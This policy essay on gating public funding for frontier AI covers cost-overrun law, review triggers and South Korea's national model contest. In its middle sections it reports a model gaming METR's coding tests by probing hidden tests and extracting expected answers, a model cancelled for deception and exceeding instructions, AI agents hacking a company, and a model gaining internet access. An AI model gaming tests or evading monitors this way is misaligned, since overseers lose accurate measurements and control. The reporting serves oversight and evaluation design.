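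It would therefore be unwise to design a programme on the assumption that officials always cling to their own projects. A milder precaution is to write down in advance what result would end the funding. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news and found minimum targets of this kind among the most effective. Holding people accountable for how they made a decision also worked. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication from 2021, but that study tested accountability, not minimum targets.

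Targets set in advance are useful even if escalation is rare. An official who wants to continue a failing programme for any reason then has to argue publicly for changing the standard, and the developer knows from the start what it has to achieve. But targets do nothing about the soft budget constraint. If finishing really is cheaper by the time a developer misses a target, everyone involved has a good reason to waive it.

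### Small grants and larger ones

Some of the best evidence on staged public money comes from the US Energy Department's grants to small companies under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. In 2013, a company could win up to $150,000 in Phase 1 for about nine months of early testing. Winners that showed progress could then apply for Phase 2, which offered up to $1 million over two years. The economist Sabrina Howell studied the applicants and published her main results in *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017).

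Winners may do better than losers simply because they were better companies, so Howell compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for an award, a method called regression discontinuity design. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many awards there would be, which a separate office decided. Companies on either side of the cutoff were therefore much alike, and luck largely decided which of them got the money.

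The first-phase grants made a large difference. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), estimated that a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Later work with census data found that the grants left companies with about 19% more employees than they would otherwise have had (Howell, 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*). When each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it, the grants also raised patenting by about 250% from an average of 12.

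The Phase 2 results were much weaker. In the 2019 analysis, the Phase 2 grant doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, but had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Phase 1 added about 30 citation-weighted patents for $150,000 and Phase 2 added about 20 for $1 million, so by a rough calculation Phase 1 produced ten times as many per dollar.

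The Phase 2 comparison is less reliable, because each competition had too few applicants to compare those near the award cutoff. Howell compared winners with losers directly, which tends to overstate the grant's benefits if the winners were stronger to begin with. That makes the gain in patents less certain and the lack of growth more convincing. Howell also measured outcomes only for applicants, so these figures would miss the related innovation that Cohen et al. (2026) argue the department's awards can stimulate at other companies.

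The second phase was probably weak partly because many of the best companies had left by then. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of them had raised venture capital, as Howell explained in a later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Phase 1 had helped good companies prove themselves, but the Phase 2 rules then discouraged them from applying, because a company could not change its business strategy and investors could not own more than half of it.

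Howell concluded that the first-phase grants helped companies because the money paid for a working test, which they could show to investors. The grants were less likely to have helped by serving as a government seal of approval, since the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would later succeed. Investors could learn much more from seeing the technology work than reviewers had learned from reading proposals. This supports the idea behind the worked example, that a government should pay for an early result before it pays for the rest.

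It doesn't measure option value directly, however. Every applicant faced the same two phases, so nobody knows how the companies would have done with all the money at once. South Korea's planned frontier project is also about 23,000 times the size of a Phase 1 grant, and few outside investors could take over a developer of that size if the state stopped funding it.

### A company that missed its milestones

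NASA's commercial cargo programme is a better example of a government that carried out its threat. NASA wanted private companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station, and signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to share the cost of developing the vehicles. It paid each company a fixed sum for each agreed milestone it reached. Some milestones were technical, and others required the company to raise money from private investors.

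Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the money it had promised. NASA ended the agreement with most of the funding unspent, ran a new competition for the remainder and chose Orbital Sciences. Both Orbital Sciences and SpaceX went on to deliver cargo to the station.

Three things made this stop easier than most. NASA still had SpaceX, so it wasn't ending the whole effort. The money went to another company instead of back to the treasury, which the officials in charge probably found easier to accept than a smaller budget. Most importantly, because of the financing milestones, NASA did not have to rely on its own opinion of the rocket. Investors with nothing yet at stake, the kind of newcomers Dewatripont and Maskin's model requires, looked at the company and declined to invest.

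The milestones were also unusually easy to judge, because each had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company had raised the money or a capsule had reached the station. A government could set a financing milestone for a frontier developer just as easily, but it would learn only whether investors expected a profit, and investors might be most eager to fund a model that was both capable and dangerous.

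### The case for tolerating early failure

Strict gates can cause problems even when the government enforces them, because a developer that knows one failure will end its funding has a reason to avoid anything that might fail. Suppose it can use a familiar method, which has a 90% chance of passing the first gate and leads to a model worth 120, or a new one, which has a 40% chance and leads to a model worth 300. The government should prefer the new method, since its expected value is 0.4 × 300 = 120, compared with 0.9 × 120 = 108 for the familiar one. But the developer will choose the familiar method, because its next payment depends on passing.

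In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) found that a contract meant to get people to try new methods should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and reserve the large rewards for long-term success. Ordinary performance pay punishes failure throughout, which suits work where everyone knows the best method.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds people for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, usually support a defined project for a shorter period. Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on public grants, and moved into newer topics. However, the foundation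 chose its investigators for their promise, so some of the difference may come from talent that the comparison did not fully capture.

Dewatripont and Maskin concluded that the same split between lenders that deters poor projects also makes it harder to finance excellent ones that are slow to pay off. In a longer version of their model, good entrepreneurs respond by choosing quick, moderately profitable projects, and everyone can end up worse off than under a few large banks that tolerate some losses.

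Strict specifications can have a similar effect. The US Air Force traditionally ran small-business competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint, and after 2018 added a competition in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. According to Howell's NBER summary, winning the open competition raised a company's chances of selling its technology to the military, attracting venture capital and filing patents, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. A ministry that fixes every milestone of a frontier programme at the start risks the same result, because the developer has to keep working towards targets that may no longer make sense.

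The argument for tolerance carries over to AI only in part, because a biologist's failed experiment costs far less than a failed training run. In the worked example, suppose the trial model turns out poor and the developer asks for another 20 to try a different method. The extra attempt is worthwhile if its chance *q* of turning a poor result into a good one satisfies

170*q* − 15(1 − *q*) − 20 > −15,

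or *q* above about 11%. But if the developer has already completed the full run, has a model worth 40 and wants another 80 to try again, the condition is

(250 − 40)*q* > 80,

or *q* above 38%. If the repeated run also had a 10% chance of producing the dangerous model, and nobody would notice in time, the developer would need about a 50% chance of success. A government can therefore afford to be patient with small experiments, including ones that fail completely, but it should be far stricter before it pays for a large run. Tolerating technical failure also doesn't require it to tolerate a failed safety test.

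It may be hard to keep spending low in the first phase. If South Korea's science ministry buys all the processors for its frontier project before it has seen a trial model, it will have paid for most of phase two during phase one. Finishing a poor model will then appear to cost little more than electricity and salaries, so almost any model will look worth finishing. But the processors have other uses, so using them for this project still has a cost. The ministry could correct for this by charging the project what another user would pay for the same processor time, and by counting that charge at every review.

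## Reviews that decide whether a programme continues

Charging a project for its processors gives reviewers an accurate figure for its cost, but they also need rules for the review itself. A review gate has five parts, which a funder can set separately: the trigger that starts the review, the evidence considered, who judges it, what happens by default if nobody decides, and the consequence of the decision.

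The simplest way to trigger a review is to set a date. Everyone knows when it is coming, so officials can book testers in advance, but a model may become dangerous months before the review. A spending threshold is almost as simple, provided the contract lets the government see the accounts. A funder can also call a review once a training run has used, say, a tenth of its planned computing power, which a government that owns the machine can check in its own records. However, a developer can make a trained model considerably more capable with little extra computing, for example by giving it better tools, and the recorded total will hardly change.

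A capability trigger, such as "the model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help", is closer to what the funder cares about, but someone has to keep testing the model to notice when it has gained that capability. An agreement can also list several triggers and require a review as soon as the first one is met.

The reviewer might be the official who proposed the programme, a committee of outsiders, or the developer. The official has a reputation at stake, and the outsiders depend on whoever gives them access to the model. The developer knows the most but also has the most to lose. If reviewers can only approve full payment or cancel the programme, they will probably often approve full payment. They can respond better to a moderately worrying result if they can also withhold part of the money or order a smaller training run.

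### What happens if nobody decides

When a review runs late or a committee splits, the next payment still goes out under a "continue unless stopped" rule, but under a "stop unless approved" rule the funder holds the money until someone approves it.

Which rule is better depends on how bad the worst ending could be. Take again the invented programme that had spent 20 and needed another 80, with a 30% chance of a good model worth 250. Let *d* be the chance of a dangerous model worth −200, and let the remaining probability go to a poor model worth 40. If nobody decides and the work carries on, the rest of the programme is worth

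0.3 × 250 + (0.7 − *d*) × 40 − 200*d* − 80 = 23 − 240*d*.

Stopping means a loss of 15. The two options break even when *d* is about 16%, so at the original 20% stopping is the slightly better default. If the harm is 1,000 rather than 200, the break-even point falls to about 4%. A programme whose worst outcome is a wasted budget may well do better to continue by default, and few people would want a university group to have to ask permission every quarter.

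The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. Under "continue unless stopped", a developer with bad news gains from every week of delay, so it has a reason to answer questions slowly. Under "stop unless approved", it will press the reviewers to finish, but an official can end a sound programme by ignoring it. A funder can reduce that risk by giving reviewers a deadline and covering the developer's staff costs if they miss it.

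OpenAI applies a stop-by-default rule with a much shorter deadline. It expanded its automatic monitoring of models that use tools after its AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

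### A law that presumes termination

The best-documented stop-by-default rule for public programmes is probably the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1982 to control the cost of weapons. Growth in a programme's unit cost triggers the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines unit cost as either total programme cost or procurement cost, divided by the number of units, and describes two levels of breach. A breach is significant if unit cost grows 15% over the current baseline estimate or 30% over the original one, and critical if it grows 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original. Only a critical breach puts the programme's survival in question.

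The second baseline, the original estimate, closes a loophole created by the Pentagon's ability to revise a programme's current baseline. Three successive rises of 14%, each followed by a new current baseline, would never reach the 15% threshold, even though together they add 48%. Measured against the original estimate, the third rise is a significant breach.

The trigger can also apply when nothing has become more expensive. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion to develop and the Pentagon plans to buy 100 at $100 million each. The unit cost, including development, is $200 million. If the Pentagon then cuts the order to 50, each missile carries twice as much of the development cost and the unit cost rises to $300 million. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* traces some real breaches to such cuts.

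The U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* requires the defence secretary to find the root cause of a critical breach and reassess the programme. The reassessment covers the cost of finishing as planned, the cost with reasonable changes, the rough cost of alternatives, and the money other programmes would lose. The law then presumes that the programme will end unless the secretary certifies to Congress, among other things, that continuing is essential to national security. Without that certification, the Pentagon may not commit money to the programme's major contracts, so the funding stops even if nobody orders a halt. This presumption was still in the law in April 2026.

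Defense secretaries usually sign the certification that lets a programme continue after a critical breach. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, cites a 2016 Congressional Research Service count of 37 major programmes with breaches since 2007, only four of which ended through Nunn-McCurdy. That is about 11%, but the count includes significant breaches, which carry no presumption of termination, so the share for critical breaches alone may be higher. The Pentagon later counted 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. None of these figures measures how many managers cut costs in time to avoid a breach.

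### Sentinel

The Sentinel programme is building a replacement for the Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a cost breach. On 8 July the Pentagon said the programme would continue at an expected cost of $140.9 billion, 81% above the earlier estimate, according to Janes. As GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) explains, the Pentagon also withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval, which a major programme needs before full development, so Sentinel had to return to the design stage.

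The changes made in the review cut Sentinel's projected cost by about $19 billion. Without them, the programme would have cost about $160 billion, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*. The revised projection was still $63 billion above the original $78 billion, according to The Washington Times (2026), which also reported a four-year delay to the first flight, now due in March 2028. In April 2026, more than two years after the breach, the official in charge was still promising a formal cost estimate by the summer, according to Salem's (2026) *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*.

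The secretary had less choice in practice than in law, because the Minuteman III is ageing and no other replacement was close to ready. Termination would have meant starting again. The Project On Government Oversight has proposed that programmes should need congressional approval to continue after a critical breach. This would take the decision away from the department that runs the programme, although members of Congress with missile factories in their districts are not neutral either.

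### Why a cost trigger misses danger

A frontier model can come in under budget and still help criminals attack a hospital. Low cost may even increase the risk of misuse, because more people can afford to run the model. Unit cost also means little for software, since copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

A cost trigger can make a programme less safe. Suppose a project has a baseline cost of 100, including 10 for safety testing, and is now expected to cost 126. That exceeds Nunn-McCurdy's 25% threshold for a critical breach, which carries a presumption of termination. If the developer drops the safety tests, the expected cost falls to 116, the breach is only significant, and the presumption no longer applies.

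The law covers only the largest weapons programmes. For 2026 Congress raised the threshold even for the lesser category of "major system", from $115 million of research and development to $275 million, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*. Each of the Pentagon's AI agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, which is below that threshold.

### Measuring a model that cheats

A capability trigger needs a number, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had great difficulty producing one in June. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

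METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts. Suppose a funder had agreed to hold a review once a model passed 40 hours, roughly a working week.

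| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

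How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on what the review is for. If the score determines a milestone payment, cheating should count as failure, because the government wants finished work. If the score is used to judge whether the model is dangerous, the right rule is much less clear, because a model that can break into hidden test files has shown some of the skill that worries reviewers. The developer wants a high score when payment depends on it and a low score when a high one could halt the programme. The government and the developer therefore need to agree on the scoring rule before anyone has seen a result, and on what to do if the confidence interval includes the limit.

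A finding of little misbehaviour can also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

METR's independence was also limited, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that the company could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government that wants to use such a test to decide whether a programme continues would need its own right to receive the full results.

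### How far a model moves between reviews

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months. The table compares this with doubling every seven months.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
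| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

Reviewers have to leave room for this growth. At the faster pace, a funder that wants to stay below 40 hours until the next review has to act at about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8) if reviews are six-monthly, or at about 5 hours if they are yearly. Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is below the six-monthly limit but above the yearly one.

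Slow reviews shrink the margin further. If testing and writing up take two months, the evidence will be eight months old by the next six-monthly review. The horizon could grow fourfold in that time, so the limit falls to 10 hours and Sol fails after all. The Pentagon took nearly six months to decide on Sentinel after the Air Force reported the breach, and a frontier model's time horizon could grow about 2.7-fold in that time.

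This arithmetic describes a smooth trend across many developers, but a single programme advances in jumps, whenever a new model finishes training. A review on a fixed date can easily fall just before a jump, so it makes sense for certain events to trigger a review too. OpenAI uses both in its reporting under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and revises them if further training or new connections raise the risk.

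### The laboratories' own gates

On paper, several developers already use capability thresholds to decide whether a model can proceed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm counts as "High" and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could open new routes to severe harm counts as "Critical" and also needs safeguards during development.

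These policies have delayed work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security linked the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the cancellation at length.

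OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, including the decision to start again. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and it resumed training on 1 October with extra safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A funder might have wanted to hear from the evaluators before training resumed, although their findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early.

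On 28 September OpenAI went further and proposed that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI aims for these documents to become safety cases eventually. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring a safety case means that work stops unless it is approved, because the developer has to show that the system is safe rather than wait for someone else to find a danger.

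OpenAI's guidelines let each of several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a training run. They also hold the executives who run the training accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that its advisory group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the decisions.

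OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The developer of a new frontier model has much less evidence to draw on than an aircraft engineer, who can often cite thousands of hours of similar flights.

### What binds a developer

The law requires some safety practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company can generally drop these extra practices unless a contract with a customer requires them.

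Government testing institutes could provide the independent evidence that company policies lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models, largely through voluntary arrangements with developers. Neither was set up with the power to block a release. A ministry that pays for a model could make an institute's test a condition of the next payment, which would give the institute some influence without a new law.

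The most prominent recent American effort creates no such condition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee then oversee the result. The accord sets no common testing method, and the government appoints no auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

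The first visible outcome was a timetable agreed on 3 December. The signatories (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. Under the accord, companies are also expected to fix any problems they find, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not require them to stop training in the meantime.

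Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The group has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, but discussed no new rules at its first meeting. Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

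The group's most useful contribution to funding decisions may be a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build it, and his department also buys from several of these companies. If its contracts required a review after a serious report, the department could act before the next scheduled review.

| Gate | Who decides | If nobody decides | What it rests on |
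|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy review | Defence secretary | The programme should end | Statute that binds the Pentagon |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | The model stays at its current stage | Company policy |
| METR's evaluation of Sol | METR reports, OpenAI decides | OpenAI may release the model | Voluntary cooperation under a non-disclosure agreement |
| White House accord | Each company and its board | Work continues | Voluntary pledge |

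None of these gives a government funder a contractual right to halt a developer's training run. South Korea's national contest comes closer, because the state drops developers from the programme after each round.

### Making a safety case a condition of payment

A funder could refuse to pay for a large training run until someone it trusts has accepted the developer's safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. The funding agreement would have to specify who judges the case, what it must demonstrate (for example, that the model cannot reach the internet during training), and who pays for idle staff and processors during the review.

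Giving several reviewers a veto each, as OpenAI proposes for its own managers, catches more dangerous models but also blocks more good ones. The invented programme was worth 20.5 with perfect reviews and a settlement of 15 for each stop. Suppose a single reviewer misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The programme is then worth

20.5 − 53 × 0.4 − 55.5 × 0.1 ≈ −6.3.

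If three such reviewers each hold a veto and make mistakes independently, 6.4% of dangerous models pass all three (0.4³) and 27% of good ones fail (1 − 0.9³). The value rises to about 2.1, so the programme is barely worth having.

It is hard to keep the reviewers independent. If all three read the same document from the developer, and it leaves out a problem, they may all miss the same dangerous models while still disagreeing about the good ones. In that case, the miss rate stays at 40%, the false alarm rate stays at 27%, and the value drops to about −15.7, which is worse than with one reviewer. A funder would do better to have at least one reviewer test the model directly, with access that the developer cannot withdraw.

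## Choosing among developers in rounds: South Korea's national model contest

South Korea's science ministry can take back chips from a developer it decides against, a power that most reviewers of frontier AI lack. In June 2025 the ministry launched a contest to produce a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading systems. It chose to fund several teams and drop the weakest after each round, a method known as down-selection.

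On 4 August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily listed five unsuccessful competitors, including the internet company Kakao and a much smaller firm, Motif Technologies. The ministry planned to cut one team every six months until two remained.

Most of the support came in kind. A team could have 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100s for the rest of the year. It could also have 2.8 billion won to build its own training data, as well as access to data that the ministry bought for all the teams. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the five contestants, got no processors at first because the ministry had hired them to lease chips to the project, which meant they were supplying their rivals.

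### A rule that overrode the score

In January 2026 the ministry scored the five models out of 100. Standardised tests, called benchmarks, counted for 40 points. Ten outside specialists awarded up to 35 points after reading the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users awarded up to 25 after trying services built on the models. LG came first with 90.2, and the average was 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

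The ministry then dropped two teams instead of one. It cut NC AI, and it disqualified Naver Cloud for breaking a rule on originality. The rule let teams use open-source tools but required them to train their whole model from scratch. Naver had used freely licensed video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said the team should have reset the encoders' weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data.

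The rule makes sense if the purpose is to have people in Korea who can train every part of a model, but less sense as protection against foreign control, because the encoders came without licence restrictions and retraining them uses computing time that could have improved something else. Benchmarks alone could not have shown where the weights came from, so the reviewers also needed to see how the teams had trained their models.

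The ministry had planned to keep four teams, so it opened the vacant place to any qualified company, including the two it had just dropped. Naver declined to appeal or reapply. The place went to Motif, which the ministry had turned down the previous August.

### How the leader on the benchmark lost

The ministry scored the four remaining teams in August. Benchmarks, experts and users still counted for 40, 35 and 25 points, but the ministry had changed how teams earned some of them. In January, 20 of the benchmark points came from widely used international tests. In August, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside company's combined score from several tests, and 15 from tests by a government body, the National Information Society Agency (NIA). The ministry also gave 10 of the 25 user points to a new panel of about 185 members of the public.

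Motif led the index with 47, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). The ministry still eliminated Motif. Han and Kim (2026, *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*) obtained the company's detailed scores, which totalled 65.8. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the ministry released the four teams' average score in each category and the gap between first and fourth place.

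We can use these figures to calculate the other three teams' average scores. For instance, an average of 17.6 from the users means that the four teams received 70.4 points in total. Subtracting Motif's 14.1 leaves 56.3, an average of about 18.8 for the other three.

| Category | Points available | Motif | Average of the other three | Motif's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 | +2.8 |
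| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 | −2.3 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 | −4.7 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.9 | −4.1 |

The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding. Combined with the published gaps, the scores also imply that Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The other three were within about half a point of each other with the experts and about one point with the users. The lowest-scoring of the three that advanced must have scored roughly 68 to 70, so Motif fell two to four points short.

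Benchmarks carried the most points, but a category can decide a contest only if the teams' scores in it differ. The gap between first and fourth place was 5.0 points in the user scores and 4.0 on the benchmarks, even though users could award far fewer points. The experts could award 35 points, but their scores for the teams spanned only 2.4.

The benchmark gap was small partly because the ministry divided each team's index score by four, which turned Motif's 16-point lead over LG into 4 points. The best model in the world scored 63 on the index at the time, so even it would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points.

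If the ministry had instead given the best Korean team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif's lead over LG would have grown to 8.5 points. Motif's total would have been 78.9, against an average of 79.6 for the other three, so it might well have overtaken one of them. The choice of scoring formula may therefore have mattered as much as the weights.

### Whether 60 points should rest on judgement

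Han and Kim reported calls for the ministry to publish its detailed criteria and conversion methods, because 60 of the 100 points depended heavily on the opinions of experts and users. A company can rerun a benchmark it lost on, but it can do little with a low usability mark unless it knows what the panel was looking for.

But the ministry had good reasons to want those opinions. It was paying for models that Korean companies and public agencies would use, and the surviving teams had more to offer those users. Upstage had connected its model to an internet portal and to Korean-made AI chips, and SK Telecom had supplied one for defence work. Motif also scored low on usability with both groups of users, getting 56% of the available points from experienced users and 57% from the public.

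*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collected experts' proposals for the third round. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested limiting outside indices to a pass mark or a weight of 20–30%, arguing that relying on them more would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. The index's actual weight, 25%, was within his range. He objected more to how the ministry measured usability, and wanted reproducible figures such as response times, running costs and results from industrial trials.

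Another contributor, Park Seung-hee, a vice president at the data company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that an interface or a connected tool can make the same model seem better or worse. A team could lose points for a clumsy website. She proposed recording which version and system the panel had tried, so that someone could repeat the test.

The ministry has been working out the third-round criteria with the contestants, which should make the result easier to accept, although each team has a reason to argue for tests that suit its own model. Motif first accepted its elimination, then filed an objection nine days later, while ruling out a return for the third round. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, interpreted this as an attempt to protect Motif's future business. In October Ryu acknowledged that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated.

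The contest's best result on the index came from Motif, a company that the ministry rejected twice. Motif was in the second round only because the ministry had cut an extra team in January. It's hard to know how much the contest helped Motif, but the company developed its leading model after joining.

### Nobody was close to 95%

Money Today put 95% of frontier performance at 57 on the index and listed the leading scores as 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6. However, 95% of those scores is 59.85, 58.9 and 57.95 respectively. The newspaper may have used the lowest score and dropped the decimals.

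The error does not change the outcome. Motif had reached 75% of the top score, Upstage 59%, SK Telecom 56% and LG 49%. The ministry still kept its schedule for cutting teams, which guaranteed two finalists whether or not their models met the target.

### Safety earned points but had no pass mark

The reasons reported for the three eliminations did not include a failure on safety. Safety was one of five areas covered by the NIA tests in January, along with mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. The tests were worth 10 points out of 100, so if the five areas counted equally, a model that failed every safety question would have lost 2 points. In August the ministry also gave LG credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI.

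Breaking the originality rule, by contrast, meant disqualification. The ministry was willing to enforce an absolute requirement against one of the country's biggest technology companies, but it used that power to check where a model's weights came from, not whether the model was dangerous.

This may have been reasonable for models so far behind the frontier, since a criminal could get more help from a stronger model elsewhere. But when the ministry picked the original five teams, it gave them credit for planning to release their models for other companies to use commercially. A safety check before release will therefore matter more as the models improve.

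### From several national models to one frontier project

By the time the ministry eliminated Motif, ministry officials had been planning a separate frontier model for months. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon later told parliament that this work began in April, in response to Claude Mythos, and that talks with the budget authorities started in May, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. In May and June the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that competing at the frontier would take investment on a different scale. In July Bae announced the new model, which would cost more than 3.5 trillion won. The government was therefore already reconsidering the purpose of the original project when developers competed for places in it in August.

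The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists, according to a report on a later hearing (이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). Each finalist had been due to get about 1,000 processors, and Bae worried that a jump to 10,000 or more would look like favouritism. After discussions with the budget authorities, the ministry replaced the planned grant with an equity investment and decided to invite new applications.

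In September the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the contest's final evaluation at all, according to press reports cited in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Bae promised on Facebook that it would go ahead, and on 2 October Ryu confirmed that the contest would run alongside the frontier project, with more emphasis on industrial use.

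Most of the increase in processors under the new frontier project comes from a larger budget, although the ministry described the project partly as a move away from spreading its processors thinly. The three remaining teams were due to receive about 1,000 B200s each for the third round. If the ministry had given all 3,000 to one team, that team would still have had less than a third of the 10,000 newer processors planned for the frontier project.

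### What the finalists can count on

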